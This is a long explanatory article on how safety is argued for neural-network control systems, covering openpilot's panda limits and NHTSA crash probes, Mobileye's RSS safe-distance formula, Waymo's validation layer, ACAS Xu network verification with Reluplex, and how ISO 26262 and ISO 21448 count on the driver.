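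*Understanding the openpilot Safety Model*, an undated comma.ai post about older hardware, describes a yes-or-no variable in the safety code called "controls_allowed". The variable switches on when the driver turns on cruise control and off when the driver cancels it. Pressing the brake pedal must also switch it off immediately. While it is off, the panda blocks openpilot's control messages, whatever the network outputs.

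While openpilot is on, the panda still limits what the messages can request. Under the project's current *Safety* page, the car "must not alter its trajectory too quickly for the driver to safely react". Comma.ai takes its limits from ISO 11270 and ISO 15622, the international standards for lane keeping and adaptive cruise control. At the steering limit, the car takes 0.9 seconds to move one metre sideways.

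Suppose the network mistakes a line of fresh tar for a lane marking and requests a sharp left turn at 30 metres per second. The panda blocks the message because the steering request exceeds the limit, even though "controls_allowed" is on. If the network requests a gentler but equally mistaken turn, the panda passes it on, and the car drifts left until the driver corrects it. An American motorway lane is about 3.7 metres wide, which leaves a car 1.9 metres wide with 0.9 metres on each side. The wheels could therefore cross the line within a second without breaching the limit. The limit gives the driver a little time, in which they must notice the drift and correct it.

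Comma.ai can retrain the network without changing the safety code. In the older post, it claimed that none of openpilot's "functional safety" depends on the network, and it invited users to alter the driving models freely. Comma.ai tells developers of the many modified versions, called forks, not to weaken the driver monitoring or the checks on excessive steering and acceleration. A fork that changes the safety code must still pass the full set of safety tests and cannot use the openpilot trademark. If developers break these conditions, the company bans them and their users from its servers.

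### Crashes that the limits would not prevent

Comma.ai's claim about functional safety depends on another claim in the same post, that in a Level 2 system "doing nothing is always a safe option". This is reasonable if the driver is watching the road and brakes when the car doesn't. If the driver is looking at a phone, failing to brake for a stationary car ahead can kill people. The panda checks the requests openpilot sends, but it has no rule for when openpilot should request braking and doesn't.

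On 21 September 2026, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American vehicle-safety regulator, opened an investigation into five crashes in which cars with comma.ai devices hit stopped or slow vehicles in their own lane. Lambert (2026), in *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3*, reported that the crashes killed three people and injured eleven, and that the investigation covered an estimated 30,000 devices. NHTSA had confirmed that openpilot was on or engaged in several of the crashes. Its early review suggested that openpilot "may not have adequately detected or responded to" the vehicles ahead.

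In one of the fatal crashes, in Louisiana in February 2026, a Toyota hit an empty police car standing in the left lane with its emergency lights on. Two people in the Toyota's back seats died. Infobae reported that the Toyota was running an openpilot fork called FrogPilot. In September 2026 the investigation was still preliminary, and NHTSA had not determined whether there was a defect or which software was active in each crash. It is too early to blame or clear openpilot's safety code, but a failure to brake would not have breached any limit on how strongly openpilot may steer or brake.

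Comma.ai warns in *Limitations* that openpilot's lane centring may not steer around stationary vehicles. Infobae found a similar warning about cruise control on the company's website, along with a statement that the system has limits in hard braking. A written cap on braking prevents the car from braking violently for a shadow, but it also prevents an emergency stop for a police car. If the cap were 3.5 metres per second squared, a car travelling at 30 metres per second would need 129 metres to stop, compared with 56 metres at 8 metres per second squared.

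### Mobileye's safe distance

Mobileye's limits depend on the traffic around the car. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) proposed a mathematical model called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which defines when a car is in a dangerous position and how it must respond. Its best-known formula gives the distance a car must keep from the one ahead.

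The formula assumes an unfavourable sequence of events. The front car suddenly brakes as hard as it can. For a short response time, the rear car not only fails to brake but continues to accelerate. It then brakes, though perhaps less hard than the front car. The gap must cover the difference between the distances the two cars travel before stopping:

$$d = v\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2 + \frac{(v+a\rho)^2}{2b} - \frac{w^2}{2c}$$

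Here *v* is the rear car's speed, *w* is the front car's speed and *ρ* is the rear car's response time. *a* is the rear car's greatest acceleration during that time, *b* is the minimum braking it then applies, and *c* is the front car's maximum braking. The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers before it responds, the third its braking distance, and the last the front car's braking distance. If the result is negative, the required distance is zero.

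Take two cars that are both travelling at 30 metres per second, with a response time of 0.5 seconds, *a* = 2, *b* = 4 and *c* = 8 metres per second squared:

$$d = 15 + 0.25 + 120.1 - 56.25 \approx 79\ \text{m}$$

At that speed, 79 metres is about 2.6 seconds of driving. If the gap falls below *d*, the rear car must brake at *b* or harder once the response time has passed. When the gap is above *d*, this rule doesn't restrict the planner, so a trained network can choose the path and speed while RSS rejects the dangerous choices. According to Mobileye's investor slides, RSS "separates correct from incorrect".

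The answer depends heavily on the assumed values. Each row of this table changes one of them and leaves the others as they were.

| Change to the example | Safe distance |
|---|---|
| No change | 79 m |
| Front car can brake at no more than 6 m/s² | 60 m |
| Rear car brakes at 6 m/s² or more | 39 m |
| Rear car manages only 3 m/s², for instance on worn tyres | 119 m |
| Response time is 1.5 seconds | 127 m |
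| Front car is stationary | 135 m |

Engineers and regulators therefore still have to decide how much bad luck to plan for. In RSS, they make that decision by choosing a value for *b*, which anyone can see and argue about.

It also allows mathematical proof. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) formalised RSS in KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine software decisions with continuous motion, and proved that it prevents longitudinal collisions, meaning those along the lane. The method also extends the proof to code generated from the model. The guarantee holds only under the proof's assumptions, so it no longer applies if the front car brakes harder than *c* or the rear car's brakes can't deliver *b*.

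*Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) summarises the wider ambition of RSS as zero accidents if all cars in traffic follow the rules. Most cars on real roads have human drivers who don't know about RSS, so a car that follows it can still be hit from behind while waiting at a red light. The name includes the word "responsibility" because the rules mainly define what a car must do to avoid causing a crash.

### Waymo's foundation model and its checker

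Waymo's taxis operate at Level 4 with nobody in the driver's seat, so the onboard checks have to catch errors that comma.ai leaves the driver to catch. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes the system being checked, which is built around a foundation model, a large network that Waymo adapts to several tasks.

The model's sensor fusion encoder combines data from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) and helps the car react quickly. Another part, a vision-language model trained using Google's Gemini, interprets unusual scenes from camera images. Waymo gives the example of a burning vehicle ahead, where this part can prompt the car to turn around or take another route even if the lane is physically clear. A third part, the world decoder, uses the output of both to predict what other road users will do and generate possible paths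 for the car.

The parts exchange embeddings and a structured description of objects, their attributes and the layout of the road. Embeddings are lists of numbers whose meaning the network has learned for itself, and they can carry details that a modular stack's labelled boxes leave out, such as a half-open car door. The structured description gives the checks explicit information to use. Training adjusts all the parts together, as in an end-to-end network. The full model is too big to run in a car, so Waymo trains a smaller "student" model to reproduce the large "teacher" model's behaviour.

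A separate validation layer then checks every path the student proposes. According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), this layer compares the paths with physical limits and traffic laws, and acts as a "hard backstop" if a path would break a limit or risk a collision. But Waymo also calls the layer "AI-based" and mentions reinforcement learning among its techniques, so at least part of it seems to be trained. Neither account separates that part from the rules an engineer could read. A trained checker may well catch more than a written one, but it is harder to inspect.

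Waymo calls the layer independent as well, but the world decoder, which generates the paths, also produces signals for checking them. It is unclear from Waymo's accounts whether the layer relies on the same encoder for its list of objects. If it does, a pedestrian the encoder misses will be absent from both the plan and the check.

Waymo uses a model called the Critic to search driving logs for poor behaviour. Waymo then generates better alternatives as training data and tests the retrained driving model in a simulator. The flagged events come from driverless trips, so no human has to take over to mark a mistake. Waymo warns that without a good Critic, the driving model risks "grading its own homework". But Waymo builds the driving model, the simulator and the Critic from the same foundation model, so all three could miss the same problems.

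### Where the limits fail

The formula gives the wrong safe distance if its inputs are wrong. Suppose a car approaches a stationary vehicle at 20 metres per second, with the same values of *ρ*, *a*, *b* and *c* as before. The safe distance is 65 metres. If perception wrongly reports that the vehicle ahead is also moving at 20 metres per second, the formula gives 40 metres, so the car travels another 25 metres before the rule applies. If the car then behaves as the formula assumes, it hits the stationary vehicle at about 14 metres per second. If perception misses the vehicle altogether, the formula can't be applied to it.

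Following traffic laws also depends on perception. American drivers must generally stop for a school bus with flashing red lights, a rule that is easy to write down. In December 2025 Waymo filed a recall because its cars sometimes passed such buses, and it reported that every affected car had received a software update by 17 November. NHTSA later found that most of the incidents reported in its investigation had occurred after that date. On 6 November 2026 it opened a further inquiry, still open that month, into whether the fix was adequate and why the incidents continued. NHTSA's summary does not mention the validation layer, which checks the car's paths against traffic laws. The cars may have failed to recognise the lights or the stop arm, or the software may have applied the rule wrongly.

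Engineers can guard against perception errors by adding sensors, but this can cause needless braking. Driving Vision News' *Mobileye CEO Presentation “Now. Next. Beyond” / Amnon Shashua @ CES 2025* describes a car with a camera, radar and lidar that brakes whenever any one of them detects an obstacle. If each sensor misses one obstacle in a hundred, and their errors are independent, all three will miss one in a million. But the car also brakes for every false alarm from every sensor, which roughly triples the needless braking.

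The distance rule can cause unwanted braking too. In dense motorway traffic, another car may move into a 79-metre gap and leave only 35 metres in front. Human drivers often accept this or ease off gradually. A strict reading of the rule requires firm braking, which may surprise the driver behind. Under RSS, that braking is not a fault, because the following driver is responsible for keeping enough distance.

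This is one of several harmful acts that can stay within every limit. Driving past the burning vehicle in Waymo's example might break no traffic law and involve no predicted collision. Waymo relies on its vision-language model for such cases. *Mobileye Develops a "Social Intelligence" Layer for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Schwiger, 2026) reports that Mobileye is developing a similar layer for slower reasoning about context. In both designs, a learned component still has to recognise when a lawful and physically clear path is a bad idea.

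### The argument over a single network

The developers of these layers accept most of this but argue that the alternative is worse. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) quotes Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs Waymo's onboard software, as warning that even the best AI models "still hallucinate", meaning they confidently produce false output. If a network will occasionally propose a terrible path for no reason anyone can find, something else should check the path before the car follows it. This argument does not depend on who makes it, though Waymo has a commercial interest in it because its newer rivals hope to catch up with simpler designs.

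The idea is also older than trained driving networks. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to RSS, cites earlier work on "simplex" architectures, in which a simple, trusted controller takes over when a more capable but less trusted one is about to take the system out of its safe region. Mobileye uses a related arrangement called Primary-Guardian-Fallback. One subsystem makes the driving decisions, a second checks them, and a third supplies a replacement for any the second rejects, so at least two must fail before the car does something dangerous. As with Waymo's layer, this works only if the subsystems don't fail together.

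Mobileye also makes a statistical argument. Its slides distinguish between bias, the error from a system too simple to represent reality, and variance, the error from a system that fits its training examples too closely and fails on new ones. Written structure such as RSS increases bias but reduces variance. Mobileye's *Compound AI* (2025) presents the company's mix of end-to-end learning and purpose-built parts as the better compromise, and GM's *Compound AI* (2026) makes a similar case. A company with enough varied data could reply that the data reduce variance without adding bias. This is roughly Tesla's position, and its fleet gives it more reason than most companies to hold it.

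Ashok Elluswamy's arguments for Tesla's single network were mainly about planners, but some of them also apply to safety layers. His example of a puddle that fills the lane is a problem for any absolute ban on entering the oncoming lane. Engineers can write an exception for puddles, then others for fallen branches and double-parked vans, until the safety layer has to cover the many rare cases that the network was supposed to handle. His clip of FSD braking early for a spinning car is weaker evidence against a safety layer, because a layer that can only add braking would not have stopped the network from braking early.

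The stronger objection is that the layer sometimes intervenes needlessly, which matters more as the network improves. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a network proposes ten paths per million miles that would end in a crash, and the layer stops nine of them. The layer also brakes needlessly 100 times, and two of those times it causes a rear-end crash. Overall, it cuts crashes from ten to three. Now suppose retraining cuts the network's dangerous paths to one per million miles, while the layer stays the same. There would then be one crash per million miles without the layer and an average of 2.1 with it, two of them caused by needless braking.

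Developers can avoid this outcome by making the layer more precise as the network improves. *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary* (2026) argues for separate monitoring and intervention layers in robots and other physical AI systems. It proposes designing the layers together so that they divide the caution between them and interfere less often. It also suggests aligning the layers' internal representations, which may reduce false alarms but could also make the layers more likely to misjudge the same scene.

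To find out whether a particular car's safety layer now does more harm than good, the developer would need to count the dangerous paths the layer stops and the crashes its needless braking causes. Waymo's two accounts of its validation layer include neither number.

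## ACAS Xu: replacing an aircraft collision-avoidance table with neural networks

Before anyone trained a network for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, engineers computed what the system should do in each of 120 million situations. Researchers could therefore compare the network with a full description of its intended behaviour, and in some cases they could prove that the two agreed. Nobody can write such a description for every road scene, and Mobileye's and Waymo's checks rule out only some of a driving system's choices.

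### Computing the table

Large commercial aircraft carry TCAS, a system that warns pilots about nearby aircraft and tells them to climb or descend. ACAS X is a newer family of such systems, and ACAS Xu is the version for unmanned aircraft. Most of the neural network research on ACAS Xu concerns its horizontal advisories. Once a second, the system chooses among "clear of conflict", a weak left or right turn (1.5 degrees per second), and a strong left or right turn (3 degrees per second).

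The choice of advisory depends on seven quantities. Five describe the encounter as seen from above: the distance and direction to the other aircraft (the "intruder"), its relative heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. The other two are the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation and the previous advisory, which helps prevent needless changes of direction.

Engineers didn't write a rule for each combination. They described how aircraft move, how uncertain that movement is, and how bad each outcome would be, with a near collision costing far more than an unnecessary alert. A method called dynamic programming then calculated the cost *Q* of giving advisory *a* in situation *s*:

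$$Q(s,a)=c(s,a)+\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,\min_{a'}Q(s',a')$$

Here *c* is the immediate cost, and *P* is the probability that situation *s′* comes next. The equation adds the immediate cost to the expected cost of everything that follows, assuming the system issues the best advisories from then on. The computer starts from situations whose outcome is known, such as two aircraft about to collide, and works backwards. In flight, the system looks up the current situation and issues the advisory with the lowest cost.

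*Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) reports that the calculation produced hundreds of gigabytes of numbers. Engineers removed entries where neighbouring values were similar, which made the table 180 times smaller. That left 120 million situations with five numbers each, or about 2.4 gigabytes.

### From 600 million numbers to 600,000

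The table takes up 2.4 gigabytes and would have to shrink to less than about 120 megabytes to run on older, approved aircraft hardware. A modern computer could easily hold the full table, but certifying new hardware is slow and expensive. Decision trees of up to 100 megabytes chose a different advisory from the table in more than 6% of situations. Julian and four co-authors proposed a neural network in 2016, and the 2018 paper describes one with about 600,000 parameters. That network takes up 2.4 megabytes, a thousandth of the table's size, and chooses a different advisory from the table in about 2% of situations.

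The training data contained every situation in the table with its correct costs, so the researchers didn't have to search for good examples, whereas Tesla has to search for examples of full stops at stop signs. Even so, a network trained with ordinary squared error kept only 72–74% of the table's turning advisories, because small errors can change which advisory has the lowest cost. Suppose the table gives a weak left turn a cost of 10.0 and a strong left turn 10.2, while the network outputs 10.2 and 10.1. Both errors are tiny, but the network now advises the strong turn instead of the weak one. The researchers then penalised errors more heavily when they raised the cost of the best advisory or lowered the cost of another, and the figure rose to 90–94%.

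The network was also fifty times slower than a table lookup. With as many as 30 intruders nearby and uncertain measurements of each, the system may need hundreds of evaluations per second. The researchers therefore trained 45 small networks, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the time until vertical separation is lost. Each network has about 11,000 parameters, and each evaluation uses only one network.

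At first, the small networks allowed 1.85 near collisions per 10,000 simulated encounters, compared with 1.47 for the table. One cause was a jump in the table's values, created by a penalty for ending an alert while the aircraft are still due to pass within 4,000 feet of each other. A network's output changes continuously, so it reproduced this jump poorly and became less accurate elsewhere too. The researchers removed the penalty from the training data and added it to the network's output with a short hand-written formula. They also trained the networks to allow for adjustments that engineers make to the table's values in flight. After both changes, the rate fell to 1.45.

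In 10 million simulated encounters, the networks had roughly 1,450 near collisions and the table had roughly 1,470, too small a difference to show that the networks are safer. The networks also reversed the direction of a turn slightly more often. But a network is not always wrong when it disagrees with the table, because in some encounters the networks avoided a near collision that the table did not. Julian and colleagues explain that the table uses the answer for the nearest listed situation, whereas a network's output varies smoothly between situations.

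### Turning a safety property into constraints

Even 10 million simulations leave gaps between the situations tested. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, developed a solver that can cover a whole range of inputs at once. They applied it to an early prototype of the 45 networks, each containing 300 rectified linear units, or ReLUs. A ReLU passes on a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero:

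$$\text{ReLU}(z)=\max(0,z)$$

Apart from the ReLUs, these networks only multiply by fixed weights and add. Once you know which ReLUs are active (passing on their input) and which are inactive (outputting zero), the whole network reduces to a linear formula. Such a network is called piecewise linear because each region of the input space has its own linear formula.

To check a property, the solver searches for a violation. It combines the limits on the inputs, the network's equations and a statement that the output is wrong. Any input that satisfies all of these constraints is a counterexample. If no such input exists, the property holds throughout the range.

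Consider a tiny network with one input *x* and the output

$$y=\max(0,x)+\max(0,-x)$$

Suppose you want to prove that *y* stays below 1.5 whenever *x* is between −1 and 1. The solver looks for an *x* in that range that makes *y* at least 1.5. It splits the problem into two cases, depending on whether the first ReLU is active. If it is active, *x* is zero or more, so the second ReLU outputs zero and *y* equals *x*, which is at most 1. If it is inactive, *x* is zero or less and *y* equals −*x*, which is also at most 1. Neither case contains an *x* that violates the property, so the property holds.

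With 300 ReLUs, splitting on every one could produce 2³⁰⁰ cases. Reluplex avoids most of them by extending the simplex method, a standard way of solving linear constraints. It temporarily allows a ReLU's input and output to be inconsistent, then tries to repair them, and splits on a ReLU only after repairing it five times. Each split also narrows the possible values elsewhere, which can settle other ReLUs, as it did in the tiny network. Katz and colleagues found that splitting on about 10% of the ReLUs often settled all the others.

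### What the solver proved

One of the ten properties requires that "clear of conflict" is never the best-rated advisory when an intruder is straight ahead and flying towards the aircraft. It applies when the intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, within about 3.4 degrees of straight ahead, and on a heading within about 2.4 degrees of exactly opposite. Both aircraft must be flying at more than 290 metres per second. Reluplex searched for an input within these limits that violated the property and found none in any of the 42 networks tested. The search took nearly eight hours and 52,080 splits.

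This guarantee is modest because at those speeds the aircraft would meet in less than a second, so turning would probably come too late. The proof rules out an absurd answer in that situation, but it doesn't show that the system would have avoided getting there.

| Property | Networks tested | Result | Time for settled cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distant, much slower intruder: cost of "clear" stays below a limit | 45 | True for 41, undecided for 4 | 110 hours |
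| Distant, much slower intruder: "clear" is never rated worst | 36 | True for 1, false for 35 | 23 hours |
| Intruder ahead and approaching: never "clear" | 42 | True for all | 7.8 hours |
| Intruder ahead, flying away more slowly: never "clear" | 42 | True for all | 3.5 hours |
| Near intruder approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | True | 5.4 hours |
| Distant intruder, previously "clear": "clear" | 1 | True | 50 hours |
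| Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | Undecided | – |
| Large vertical separation, previously "weak left": "clear" or "weak left" | 1 | False | 11 hours |
| Nearby intruder, previously "weak right": "strong left" | 1 | True | 28 hours |
| Distant intruder, previously "strong left": "clear" | 1 | True | 5.5 hours |

The failure after a "weak left" advisory was a real fault. Reluplex found an input for which the network disagreed with the original collision-avoidance table, confirming a discrepancy that had appeared in simulations, and the researchers planned to retrain the network. They judged the 35 failures in the second row of the results table acceptable. The networks tend strongly to repeat the previous advisory, so they may continue a turn even when the intruder is far away. The researchers decided that the mistake was in their own property, which was too strict.

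Reluplex was fast for 2017. It solved all eight simpler questions in a test with a four-hour limit, while the best general-purpose solver solved three. But Reluplex used rounded arithmetic for speed, and Katz and colleagues acknowledged that their checks on rounding errors did not fully guarantee its answers. They also did not prove that following the networks' advisories prevents collisions.

### Keeping part of the table

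Ten properties cover little of what ACAS Xu does. Damour and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System*, considered them insufficient for certification. They proposed using the network only where it matches the table, and the original table everywhere else.

The method divides the input space into boxes whose corners are entries in the table. If the table gives "strong left" at every corner of a box, the network must give "strong left" everywhere inside it. If some corners give "strong left" and others "weak left", the network may give either. A fast, approximate tool first proved agreement where it could, in about 15 minutes. Slower solvers, including Reluplex, then took 48 to 63 hours to examine the remaining boxes.

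The aircraft carries the network, a list of the boxes that failed, and the table's answers for those boxes. In flight, hand-written code finds the box containing the current situation. If that box passed, the network supplies the advisory; otherwise, the table does. Engineers decide where to trust the network before the aircraft flies, whereas a safety layer in a car has to judge a proposed path while the car is moving.

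The list for Katz and colleagues' networks took up 974 kilobytes. At 24 bytes per box, that is around 40,000 of the 304,000 boxes tested. Damour and colleagues trained networks specifically to match the table, and the list for these networks took up only about 4 kilobytes, or fewer than 200 boxes. Storing the list therefore uses very little of the memory saved by replacing the table.

However, the test covered only a small part of the problem, with the aircraft at the same height and flying at fixed speeds of 438 and 414 feet per second. Allowing the speeds to vary would require nearly 37 billion boxes. The researchers argued that the chosen speeds are the worst case "most of the time", which leaves the exceptions unproven. Requiring the network to agree with the table also gives up any benefit from the network's smoother answers, but it lets certifiers judge the network against a table whose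 behaviour they have already accepted.

### The pilot's part, and what has flown

On an aircraft with TCAS, the pilot carries out the advisory but has little opportunity to check it, because it may come seconds before a collision and the other aircraft may not be visible. The pilot might be suspicious of a wrong turn advisory, but has nothing to react to when the system wrongly reports "clear of conflict". The pilot therefore catches few of the system's errors, and most of the evidence that the system is safe has to come from work done before the flight.

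ACAS Xu is designed for drones and air taxis that can turn automatically, which removes the pilot's delay. For example, an aircraft flying at 100 metres per second and making a strong turn moves about 950 metres sideways in 20 seconds. If a remote pilot takes five seconds to respond, the aircraft turns for only 15 seconds and moves about 560 metres sideways. An automatic response also removes the last person who could refuse a bad advisory.

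The networks are research prototypes. ACAS Xu flew on NASA's unmanned Ikhana aircraft in 2014, before the work on networks, so the flight test is evidence for the original design. The results for the networks come from simulations and solvers. In 2018, Julian and colleagues called the use of neural networks in certified, safety-critical avionics "unprecedented". Slides by Pagetti (2023) still presented the hybrid of network and table as a research topic.

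### Certification guidance in 2026

Military Aerospace's *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* explains why networks fit poorly into existing certification. Developers must connect each software function to a documented requirement and show by testing that the software meets it, but nobody writes requirements for a network's individual parameters. ACAS Xu has an unusual advantage because its table can serve as the requirement. *Toward the certification of safety-related systems using ML techniques* (2022) uses ACAS Xu to develop a certification argument based on the coming industry standard.

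That standard is called ARP6983 at SAE International and ED-324 at EUROCAE, the European body for aviation equipment standards. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) describes a draft that covers only networks that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before they enter service. The draft also excludes human factors and any use above assurance level C. Aviation grades software by the harm a failure could cause, from A (catastrophic) to E (no effect on safety), whereas car standards also consider whether people could avoid the harm. A system whose wrong advisory could cause a mid-air collision would probably need a level above C, so the first edition may not cover ACAS Xu.

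The committee received about 1,800 comments on its first ballot. In August 2025 it aimed to publish in June 2026, while EUROCAE's *WG-114* page listed a target of 31 December 2026. So at the start of December 2026, the standard was either unpublished or only months old.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is writing its own rules, and in November 2025 it proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, they cover AI that assists people or works alongside them, and a second proposal in 2026 would apply them to particular areas of aviation. Ryan's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (10 September 2026) described the agency as still moving towards those requirements.

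EASA also issued broader draft technical guidance in June 2026, with comments due by 12 August. According to EASA (2026), the draft extends to operations where the human is remote or absent, which would include a drone that avoids collisions by itself. In a paper for a conference that September, EASA called for a workable human role, including training, alerts and a way to override the system, and warned that simply placing a human "in the loop" is not enough.

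### Why the proofs don't carry over to cameras

Each ACAS Xu network in these tests has five inputs, each a physical quantity, so "the intruder is less than 1,800 feet away" is a constraint on a single number. A one-megapixel colour image contains three million numbers, and no single one shows whether a pedestrian is present. To prove that a driving network always brakes for a pedestrian ahead, engineers would first have to define the set of all images that show one, in any clothing, light or weather. Nobody knows how to write that definition as constraints on pixel values. A second trained network could label the images, but the proof would then depend on that network being right.

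Engineers can prove a narrower property called local robustness, meaning that small changes to one input don't change the output. Katz and colleagues tested this at five inputs to an ACAS Xu network and found a small change that switched the advisory at two of them. For a network that processes camera images, such a proof might cover slight changes in the brightness of each pixel in one photograph, but not a pedestrian in the scene taking one step to the left, which can change thousands of pixels by large amounts.

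Size is a separate obstacle, since driving networks have far more than 300 ReLUs. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) proposes a way to extend the method to convolutional networks, which are often used for images. A faster solver would help with size, but engineers would still have to define which images count as showing a pedestrian and specify the right response to each scene. Driving has no equivalent of the ACAS Xu table.

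The method could work for part of a modular drivingSystem. If a learned planner receives the distance and speed of the car ahead as numbers, engineers can use a solver to check whether the planner brakes hard enough for all distances and speeds in a given range. Like the proof of Mobileye's safe distance, the result would hold only if those numbers were correct.

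## How automotive safety standards count on the driver

ISO 26262 is the International Organization for Standardization's functional-safety standard for road vehicles. Unlike aviation's assurance levels, its ratings take into account what a driver can do. The more carmakers can rely on the driver, the less rigorous the design of the machine has to be.

### Rating a hazard

Engineers do this analysis before they settle the details of a design. They list what the car could do wrong and the situations in which it could happen, then give each combination three ratings. Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (fatal injuries, or ones that people may not survive). Exposure runs from E0 to E4 and describes how often the car is in that situation, regardless of how often the fault occurs. Controllability runs from C0 (controllable in general) to C3 (difficult or impossible to control). *Functional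 Safety Assessment of an Automated Lane Centering System* (Becker, Yount and colleagues, 2018), a study for NHTSA, gives the standard's definition of controllability, which is how far the people involved can prevent the harm by reacting in time.

Suppose a fault makes a car steer towards the barrier at motorway speed. The crash could kill, so its severity is rated S3. Becker and colleagues use the exposure rating E4 for situations that take up more than 10% of driving time, which fits motorway driving. With these two ratings fixed, the integrity level, which sets how strict the design process must be, depends only on controllability.

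| Controllability | Drivers expected to avoid harm | Integrity level with S3 and E4 |
|---|---|---|
| C1, simply controllable | 99% or more | B |
| C2, normally controllable | 90% or more | C |
| C3, difficult to control or uncontrollable | Fewer than 90% | D |

The levels run from A to D, with D the strictest. Below A, the standard requires only ordinary quality management. When all three ratings are 1 or above, adding their digits reproduces the standard's whole table: 10 gives D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B, 7 gives A, and a lower sum falls below A. Changing the driver's rating from C3 to C2 therefore lowers the level as much as changing the situation's rating from E4 to E3.

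A higher level requires more thorough design and testing. The company may also have to add hardware, such as a second computer that can keep steering if the first one fails, so the rating of the driver can change the cost of the car.

### Testing with twenty drivers

Electronic Design's *Understanding ISO 26262 ASILs* quotes the 90% threshold for C2 from an annex to the standard. To find out whether drivers reach it, researchers often turn to the code of practice from RESPONSE 3, a European research project. Under its rule, if all 20 drivers in a representative sample control a situation, then 85% of the driving population can. The rule follows from a short calculation. If only 85% of drivers could cope, the chance that 20 drivers picked at random would all succeed is

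$$0.85^{20}\approx 0.039$$

This is below 5%, the usual limit in such tests, so 20 successes are good evidence that the true share is higher than 85%. By the same calculation, it takes 29 drivers without a failure to show 90%, the C2 threshold, so 20 are too few. Showing 99%, the C1 threshold, takes 299 drivers without a failure for a single hazard.

A company with a long list of hazards can't test them all that way. The code of practice also lets experts judge controllability, but it sets no quantifiable requirements for the experts' reviews, as Galaske, Farid and Bengler point out in *Influence of Expertise on the Judgment of Controllability*. *Agonising Over ASILS* (2018), a critique of the rating process, calls controllability the critical factor and finds it unclear how engineers should build the evidence for a rating.

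In *Development of a Performance-Based Procedure for SAE Level 2 Driver Engagement Assessments*, Wiggerich applied the twenty-driver rule to Tesla's Autopilot on a German test track. Twenty people new to such systems followed another car for about half an hour with Autopilot on, while 19 others drove the same Tesla by hand. The car in front then swerved at about 60 kilometres per hour and revealed a stationary target. Three of the Autopilot drivers hit it and none of the manual drivers did, so Autopilot failed the test.

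The sample was small, and the difference in collisions between the groups was not statistically significant. With 17 successes out of 20, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 62% to 97%. That range is consistent with either C2 or C3, but even its upper end is too low for C1.

### The same hazard with an inattentive driver

Becker and colleagues analysed a generic lane-centring system, which steers continuously to keep a car in its lane. They assigned level D to excessive steering whether or not the driver was paying attention. Only the combination of S3, E4 and C3 produces a D, so they assumed that even an attentive driver could not be counted on to correct a sudden swerve.

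They were more generous when the system steered too little, for instance by failing to follow a bend. They assigned level B with an engaged Level 2 driver and D with a disengaged one, because the car could leave a fast road and hit a rigid obstruction before the disengaged driver took control. The car, the road and the error are the same in both analyses, so the two-level difference comes from the driver. Three of the other four hazards, including an unexpected loss of lane centring, also moved from B to D.

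The team analysed both kinds of driver because people were already misusing Level 2 systems, and research on reaction times gave little reason to assume that drivers would take over immediately. A manufacturer can use the lower rating, B, for the steering only if its design keeps the driver engaged. Driver monitoring then becomes part of the safety argument, since a camera that fails to detect a distracted driver undermines that rating.

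Koopman, Kane and Black (2019) explain in *The Implicit Controllability Pitfall for autonomous system safety* that taking credit for controllability usually lowers a component's integrity requirements. Suppose a team rates a hazard C1, expecting at most one driver in 100 to fail to prevent a crash, but 15 in 100 do. Each fault is then at least fifteen times as likely to end in a crash as the team assumed. The team has also built the component to level B when an accurate rating would have required D.

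A company that turns an ordinary car into a driverless one inherits brakes and steering whose makers may have counted on a driver's help. Koopman, Kane and Black list examples such as pressing the brake pedal harder when the power assistance fails, or holding the car steady after a tyre bursts. Unless the company obtains or reconstructs the original safety analysis, it may not know which of these skills its software needs.

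### Misjudgements without a fault

ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions, such as a broken sensor or code that departs from its specification. It assumes that the intended function is safe, as ISO (2022) explains in ISO 21448, a companion standard on the "safety of the intended functionality". But a network can mistake a line of fresh tar for a lane marking even when its hardware and code work correctly, because it has learned an imperfect way to recognise lane markings. An engineer could call this weakness a systematic design fault, and ISO accepts that reading as possible, but searching for broken parts or incorrect code won't find it.

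ISO 21448 traces such hazards to a functional insufficiency combined with a triggering condition. The insufficiency may be a gap in the specification or a limit on performance, and the triggering condition is something in the situation that exposes it. In one of ISO's examples, an automatic emergency braking system on a motorway mistakes a road sign for a vehicle and brakes. The inaccurate perception is the performance insufficiency, and the circumstances that make the sign look like a vehicle are the triggering condition. If the system can't handle an uncommon road sign because nobody included it in the requirements, the insufficiency is in the specification.

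Engineers look for these combinations and then improve the system, limit where it can be used, or arrange for the driver to take over. They test the scenarios they know to be hazardous, search for ones they don't know about, and keep monitoring the cars after release.

The company also has to define how much risk is acceptable, for instance by using accident statistics. Suppose it allows one dangerous steering error per million hours. To show with 95% confidence that the system meets this limit, the company needs about three million hours of driving without such an error. A thousand cars driving eight hours a day would take just over a year to reach that total, and the company might have to start again if it retrains the network.

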